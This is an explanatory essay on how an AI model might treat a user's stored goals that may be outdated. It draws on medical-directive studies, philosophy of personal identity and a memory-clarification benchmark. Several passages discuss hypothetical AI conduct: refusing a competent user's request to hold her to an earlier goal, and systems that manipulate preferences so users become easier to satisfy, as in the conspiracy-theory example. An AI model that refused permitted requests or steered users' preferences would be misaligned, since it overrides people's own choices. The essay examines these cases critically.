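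Studies that compare people's answers at two times usually find much more change. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a summary from a US health agency, reports on older adults who rated severe conditions, such as a coma, as worse than death. For four of the five most severe conditions, between a quarter and a third of them later rated the condition better than death.

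The Dutch participants may really have been more stable, since all of them belonged to associations with strong positions on the end of life. But they were judging from memory how much they had changed, and the American students described earlier remembered less change than had occurred. The Dutch study didn't compare people's answers over time, so it can't separate the two explanations. An assistant can avoid the problem by asking the user what she wants now and comparing her answer with the entry, instead of asking whether she has changed her mind.

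The medical comparison has limits. A directive takes effect when the patient can no longer speak, and a mistake may be impossible to undo, whereas Judith can correct her plan next Monday. The patients were also facing pain, new diagnoses and death, so their rates of change are weak evidence of how long people want a promotion. Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on earlier documents. That is hard in an intensive care unit but easy for an assistant, because its user is usually there to ask.

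### When to ask

The assistant can ask about every goal at set intervals. This can catch changes that don't show up in conversation, but it could interrupt the user hundreds of times a year, mostly about goals that are still current or unrelated to what they are doing that day.

Asking only after a life event means fewer questions, but the medical studies don't agree on which events matter. Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent link between changes in health and changes in preferences. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 86% of 85 older people in Spain kept their preferences for 18 months. Illness and the death of a relative affected preferences, but a hospital stay did not. Among the Dutch participants, the death of a loved one raised the odds of altering or adding a directive by about 30%.

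An answer given straight after an event may also reflect a passing mood. Several studies in the 2025 review linked distress, depression or hopelessness to changed preferences, and if the assistant asks Judith about her goals in the week after she gives birth, her answer would mostly reflect how she feels that week. Asking whether she still wants a promotion *now that she has a baby* also implies that motherhood has changed her ambitions, which is the assumption that asking was meant to avoid. The assistant would do better to leave the baby out of the question and ask new fathers the same thing.

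The best time to ask is usually when the answer would change the advice. In December, Judith's assistant is about to decide whether her week includes evening courses, so the stakes are clear, and it needn't ask about goals that don't affect the plan. A life event can still lower its estimate of *p* without prompting a question that day. Calendar checks are worth keeping for a few important goals whose neglect the user might not notice, such as a promotion that has dropped out of her plans.

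But she has asked for a plan and may not want to answer questions first, so the assistant can write the plan and put the question underneath. Suppose this lowers the burden of asking from 1 to 0.2, but some users ignore the question. Asking this way is then more beneficial overall than asking before writing the plan, provided that at least 62% of users answer. If several goals are in doubt, the assistant can ask only about the one whose answer would be most valuable.

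### Whether models know when to ask

A language model left to decide for itself may not ask when it should. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, tested this in August 2026 with a benchmark on what they call the memory–clarification boundary. Each scenario gives the model something it might remember about a user and a later situation in which it could use it. The model chooses one of four actions:

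- **Store it.** The user always prefers dark mode and is setting up a new workspace.
- **Use it once.** The user wanted one report in a particular citation style and is now writing another.
- **Check an outside source.** A restaurant was open tonight, and the user wants to rely on that next month.
- **Ask the user.** The user says "make it like last time", and several earlier documents fit.

An assistant has to ask the user about things only the user knows. It can check the date of Judith's marathon on a website, but it has to ask her whether she still wants to run it.

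The table gives results on the 70 test scenarios, first with only the definitions of the four actions and then with five added rules for choosing between them.

| Model | All scenarios correct | Correctly chose to ask | Correctly chose to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% / 86% | 50% / 75% | 94% / 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% / 84% | 50% / 67% | 89% / 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% / 63% | 0% / 8% | 67% / 94% |
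| Gemma4-E4B | 63% / 73% | 42% / 25% | 72% / 89% |

In tests by Li and colleagues, models recognised the need to check more often than the need to ask under all 12 combinations of model and prompt. But only 12 scenarios called for a question, so a single answer changes the score for recognising the need to ask by eight percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, only three of the 12 differences were statistically significant, and none of those involved Claude. The scenarios are also rather predictable, since always choosing the usual right action for a scenario's category would score 80%.

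The models' choices also changed when Li and colleagues had them call a tool instead of naming an action. Each model made the same choice as before in only 23% to 57% of scenarios. Gemma saved information to memory 41 times out of 70 and never asked the user anything. The instructions differed too, so the switch to tools may not be the only cause.

The study provides less evidence about stale goals than its subject suggests. Eight of the 12 scenarios that called for a question came from a category of ambiguous remarks. The researchers' full guidelines include a rule to ask about an expired preference when it's unclear whether the preference still holds and acting on it would have serious consequences, which would cover Judith's promotion. However, they left that rule out of the prompts they tested and haven't yet tested a version that includes it. All four models are also weaker than the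 best available in December 2026.

Developers can have software, rather than the model, decide whether to ask. The software can estimate *p* and the stakes, work out whether a question is worth asking, and leave only the wording to the model.

### What a "yes" establishes

If Judith says yes, the assistant knows that she wants the promotion today. It should change the last-confirmed date to today, and with a 12-month half-life, it wouldn't be worth asking her again for about three months. The assistant can't infer from her answer how long she will keep wanting the promotion, and the end-of-history studies give little reason to trust her own forecast.

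A user who sincerely says yes may also answer differently if asked again later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small and they were comparing pieces of text, not goals, but it seems sensible to trust "yes, definitely" more than "I suppose so" and to store the user's exact words with the entry.

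Asking again does little to correct for reflexive answers. If 20% of users with stale goals say yes by reflex, a yes raises the chance that Judith still wants the promotion from 0.53 to 0.85. A second yes the next day adds almost nothing, because the same people would probably give the same reflexive answer. If she asks for help with her appraisal a week later, that is much better evidence that she still wants the promotion.

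The user's answer covers only what the assistant asked. If Judith says she still wants a promotion, the assistant shouldn't assume she also wants to take evening courses. If she says no to "Should this week's plan include work on your promotion?", her answer applies only to that week. If she says "yes, but not until I'm back from leave", the assistant should keep the goal active, pause the extra work and raise it again when her leave ends.

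## Telling a changed goal from a lapse

Suppose Judith's assistant has "eat vegetarian" on record, and she asks it for a steak recipe. She may have given up vegetarianism, or she may be cooking for a guest. Or this may be a *lapse*, meaning she is acting against a goal she still holds. Her request could be worded the same way in all three cases.

Discounting, expiry dates and reconfirmation all depend on some view of what counts as evidence that a goal has ended. If an assistant assumes the user has changed her mind every time she acts against a goal, it will drop the goal at the first difficult moment, when she most needs help with it. But if it dismisses every such act as a lapse, it may hold her for years to a goal she no longer has.

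Many people who consider themselves vegetarian sometimes eat meat. *Vegetarian Diet*, a review, cites research in which 51% of participants had eaten meat since becoming vegetarian, usually to avoid an awkward social situation and not because they missed it. In *The Netherlands Cohort Study*, half of the self-described vegetarians reported eating some meat, though very little. *Association Between Orthorexia and Plant-Based Diets* notes that vegans often cook animal products for other people.

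Some cases fall between a changed goal and a lapse. *It's Still an Animal that Died for Me* describes Lisa, who was strictly vegetarian for a few years, began eating meat occasionally when she got pregnant and continued after the birth. She still calls herself a vegetarian, sees the contradiction and is unhappy about it. She may have adopted a looser goal, or she may still hold the old one and keep lapsing, and she may not know which.

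Fortunately, the assistant can usually answer Judith without knowing which explanation is right:

| What is happening | Reply this evening | Stored goal |
|---|---|---|
| She is cooking for a guest | Give the recipe | Leave it active |
| She is lapsing | Give the recipe, unless she asked to be held to the goal | Leave it active |
| She has changed her mind | Give the recipe | Mark it as withdrawn |

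The bigger risk is that the assistant rewrites the memory entry because of one dinner. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) has models decide whether each remembered preference should be ignored in the current task, play a supporting role or dominate. That is sensible for choosing a reply, but a preference ignored tonight may still hold, so software should record whether a preference applies to the current task separately from whether the user still has it.

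### The case for the earlier goal

Telling a changed goal from a lapse is harder when the user asked in advance for a refusal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

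The argument for refusing is that Alice foresaw the temptation, judged while calm that giving in would be a mistake, and will probably think so again tomorrow. People may restrict their own future choices to protect something they care about more. If all of this is true, the assistant respects her wishes by refusing.

Philosophers call such an arrangement a *Ulysses contract*, after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Psychiatry has a real version, the self-binding directive. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a patient can consent in advance to involuntary admission and treatment in a future crisis, and cannot revoke that consent in the circumstances it was written for. A representative of the treatment team also signs the directive. Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives,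 but German law does not.

According to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, the main worry about self-binding directives is how to be sure that a patient's capacity to decide is really impaired when clinicians step in early. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes contracts that usually apply even when the patient is most likely legally competent.

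Alice is competent when she orders her burger, so the strongest justification for overruling a patient doesn't apply to her. No one else reviewed her instruction when she gave it, either. Her earlier request is a good reason for the assistant to remind her of it or suggest waiting half an hour, but a weaker reason to refuse outright. Refusing may also achieve little, because she can order the burger herself unless the assistant controls her bank account.

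The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a more radical defence of earlier goals. In a story from Parfit's *Reasons and persons* (1984), which Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, quotes in full, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife's consent can revoke. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and asks her to regard the man who does so as "only as his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to revoke the document, and she refuses. Parfit's defence of her has five steps:

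1. A person's identity over time consists of psychological connections, such as memories and traits of character, and these can be stronger or weaker.
2. When the connections are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier self and a later self.
3. Only the self who received a promise can release the person who made it.
4. The self who received the wife's promise had ideals that he regarded as essential to him, and he no longer exists.
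5. The wife therefore remains bound, whatever her husband now says.

Beck's main objection is that the argument proves too much. If the older man is too separate from his younger self to release his wife from her promise, then the younger man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. Beck adds that if the young man has in effect died, his wife is now a widow. Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) holds that weaker connections make past commitments less binding. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so her promise may no longer bind her. And the husband has lost his socialism but not all his memories, character and projects, so he should keep some of his right to release her.

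I think these objections defeat the argument from separate selves, but many readers will still feel that the wife did right. One reason may be that the land was meant for the peasants. If the young man had made her promise to build him a racecourse, there would be little reason to hold him to it at fifty. Judith's promotion is more like the racecourse, since it mostly concerns her. Her diet may be more like the land if she gave up meat for the sake of animals, but even then the assistant has made no promise to the animals.

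### The case for the present preference

The opposing argument also has several steps:

1. The person who wants something now will live with the result. In December, Judith is the one who would have to attend the evening courses.
2. She knows things that she couldn't have known in January, such as what an evening away from her baby is like.
3. Her experience may have changed what she values, as well as what she knows.
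4. Her January goal therefore has no special authority over her present one.

The third step draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a *transformative experience*, which people can't properly imagine beforehand and which changes some of what they care about most. Having a first child is a standard example, as are war, divorce and religious conversion. In *Transformative Choice*, Paul (2015) argues that people can't rationally decide whether to become parents based on what they think it would be like for them.

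In Paul's *Whose Preferences?*, Mrs Black states that she wants no life-prolonging treatment if she can no longer recognise her friends and family. She develops dementia and stops recognising them, but she is content and wants the treatment. According to Paul, no higher-order preference settles the conflict, because there is no fact about what Mrs Black prefers apart from what she preferred before and what she prefers after. This weakens the case for following the earlier wish, but showing that the later one should take precedence still requires the argument's first step, which is also the less controversial one.

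One objection is that people can often foresee more than Paul allows. In *Transformative experiences* (2015), a published exchange, a critic pointed out that someone with two children has a fair idea of what a third would be like, and that many childless people have looked after nieces and nephews. Paul agreed that later children are less clear cases and limited the claim to the first child.

The size of the change is also uncertain. Before building HorizonBench, the test described earlier, Li and colleagues asked 160 people to rate six preferences related to a planned life event, once before it and again two weeks after. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Unexpected events might change preferences more, and two weeks is too short to reveal slow changes.

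A different objection is that the present preference may come from exhaustion, addiction or pressure from other people. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper, suggests judging by the cause. Someone's original preferences seem the better measure of her welfare if temptation changed them, while her new ones seem better if the cause was illness or parenthood. This is about right in principle, but the causes can overlap. A new mother who orders steak at ten at night, for example, may be responding to both parenthood and temptation.

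*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that a good assistant recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, but also lets those values change through reflection, choice or even drift. The paper questions whether averaging the wishes of a person's past, present and future selves can resolve such conflicts, since nobody knows how to weight them and a person is more than a series of moments.

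### Signs of a real change, and how they mislead

**The change persists across calm moments.** A user who asks for meat dishes on three ordinary weekdays is more likely to have changed her mind than one who asks once at midnight. Suppose an assistant's memory lists Judith as vegetarian, and there is an 80% chance that she still is. Suppose also that in any week 10% of vegetarians and 40% of former vegetarians ask for a meat recipe. One request lowers the chance that she is still vegetarian to 50%, and requests in three separate weeks lower it to 6%, if the weeks are independent. They are not independent if she is asking because her father is staying for a month, and then three requests are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

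People sometimes reverse a choice even when nothing important has changed. For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the case was difficult. Some appeared to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random. The researchers argue that an AI system should follow real changes of mind and ignore changes caused by tiredness or inattention, but that choices alone don't reliably distinguish the two.

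How long a change lasts can also be misleading. A lapse caused by addiction or depression can last for months, and some people change their minds for good in a single bad night.

**The user gives reasons.** "I've been anaemic and I'm eating meat again" is better evidence of a changed goal than "I just fancy a steak". But people also find reasons for lapses. Lisa told her interviewer that a little salami from time to time was no big deal for the planet, and that it still troubled her ethically. Relying on reasons also favours users who explain themselves well, and adults don't owe an assistant an explanation for what they eat.

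**In the original entry, the user asked to be held to the goal despite later reluctance.** "Eat vegetarian" only states a goal, whereas "don't let me talk myself out of it when I'm tired" also states which of two conflicting desires should take priority. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls this a *meta-preference* and argues that we can't define someone's best interests without taking such preferences into account. The second kind of entry applies when Judith is tired and wants to skip a run.

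A user's instruction to hold her to a goal doesn't cover everything that might happen later. If she told the assistant before a pregnancy to ignore excuses about tiredness, that instruction shouldn't apply to her exhaustion just after she gives birth. She may also have chosen strong words in a burst of enthusiasm, and her preferences about how the assistant handles her goals can change like any others. If she says in a calm moment that she no longer wants the assistant to hold her to the goal, it should stop.

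**The change can be undone.** The harder a step is to reverse, the more reason the assistant has to mention the old goal before helping. If Judith skips one course, she can attend the next, but if she spends the house deposit, she may need years to replace it. Small reversible steps can also add up, as when a few skipped evenings made her miss the deadline for a senior post. Some vegetarians may see eating meat once as trivial, while others may see it as a serious wrong they can't take back. Refusing to help can also be irreversible if the chance won't come again.

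When the signs conflict, a competent adult's present request should normally decide what the assistant does today. The earlier goal can still justify a reminder. It can also justify a short delay if she asked for one earlier and the situation is the kind she had in mind. Permanently changing the stored goal requires more evidence than a reminder or delay does.

### The assistant's own influence on the goal

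All four signs treat the user's later behaviour as evidence about her, but the assistant has affected that behaviour. Judith may stay interested in promotion because the assistant puts two evening courses in her plan every week, or lose interest because it leaves them out. Either way, she may later agree with whatever the assistant assumed.

Suppose 80% of users who still want a promotion would attend a course this month, but only 10% of those who don't. If Judith attends, the chance that she still wants a promotion rises from 0.53 to 0.90. But if the assistant has been scheduling the courses, perhaps 50% of users who no longer want a promotion would attend anyway, and the chance rises only to 0.64. The assistant therefore shouldn't update the goal's last-confirmed date just because she followed its plan.

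A harder problem arises when the assistant's influence succeeds. After a year of encouragement Judith may sincerely want the promotion, and then her "yes" is true. It just isn't independent support for the assistant's decision to keep encouraging her. Carroll and colleagues make this precise by treating the user's preferences as part of what an AI system can alter. In their model, *s* is the state of the world, *θ* is the user's state of mind and *a* is the system's action. The next state depends on all three:

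𝒯(*s*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The same outcome can score well under one *θ* and badly under another, so a designer has to choose whose scores count. They compared eight choices, and four of them are most relevant to stored goals:

| Whose judgement the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at the start | It holds her to old goals, even ones that now make her miserable |
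| The user at each moment | It gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| The user at the end | It can ignore every earlier objection if she approves eventually |
| Every state of mind she could reach, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | Often it may do nothing at all |

An assistant that always follows stored goals resembles the case in the first row. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this case with Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

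Their example for the second row is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to enjoy them. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so converting him gives the highest total over any period longer than two steps. Similarly, Alice's assistant might satisfy her more by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well, and she would end up truly content.

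Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight choices either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply that influence is unavoidable and often harmless, so designers should limit it rather than try to eliminate it. They propose, among other constraints, that the user should endorse the result on reflection, and that her preferences shouldn't diverge too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline. When it's unclear what she wants, the system should keep her options open.

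The last proposal suits stored goals well and supports the earlier suggestion of replacing Judith's evening courses with a list of achievements for her appraisal. Reflective endorsement is less useful because the assistant may have shaped the person who gives it. A baseline of no intervention is also hard to define, since including the promotion in the plan supports the goal and leaving it out weakens it. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction or other serious harm.

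*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a system which learns only from past preferences gives no weight to the user's future selves. In its experiments, tying the system more closely to past preferences consistently made the population worse off. But those results are for whole populations, so they don't show how strictly an assistant should hold one person to a goal she asked it to protect.

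In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had discussed hobbies. Giving the model personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. These figures are self-reported, and people can follow advice without acquiring a new goal.

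Repeated use of an AI model seems to influence people more than the model's memory does. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who discussed relationships with an AI model on five consecutive days. Participants in every group became more willing to take its advice, whether or not it remembered earlier sessions, and memory made no significant difference to closeness or regret. The study was too short to show how a year of reminders about the same goal would affect people.

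An assistant that readily agrees with a discouraged user could make it easy for them to give up a goal. In a Stanford report (2026) on research into flattering AI advice, the researcher Cheng raises a similar worry, that AI lets people avoid friction with others even though such friction can be productive. Preferences can also shift after very little contact. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI just once made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, although the researchers asked them immediately afterwards.

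Judith's entry, "push me towards promotion", is a request to be influenced, which complicates any simple objection to influence. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people care about what causes their preferences to change, and generally welcome changes they bring about themselves. Judith gave the assistant permission to encourage her, which she can withdraw, but that permission doesn't cover hiding the choice from her, for instance by presenting a week full of courses as the only sensible plan.

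The assistant can get better evidence by recording who raised a goal first. If Judith asks about a senior post unprompted, that should count for much more than her attending a course because it was in her plan. A company could also measure directly how much the plans influence what users want, by leaving a doubtful goal out of some users' plans at random and comparing how many in each group still want it months later. It should ask for their consent first, since the experiment might lead someone to drop a goal they would otherwise have kept.
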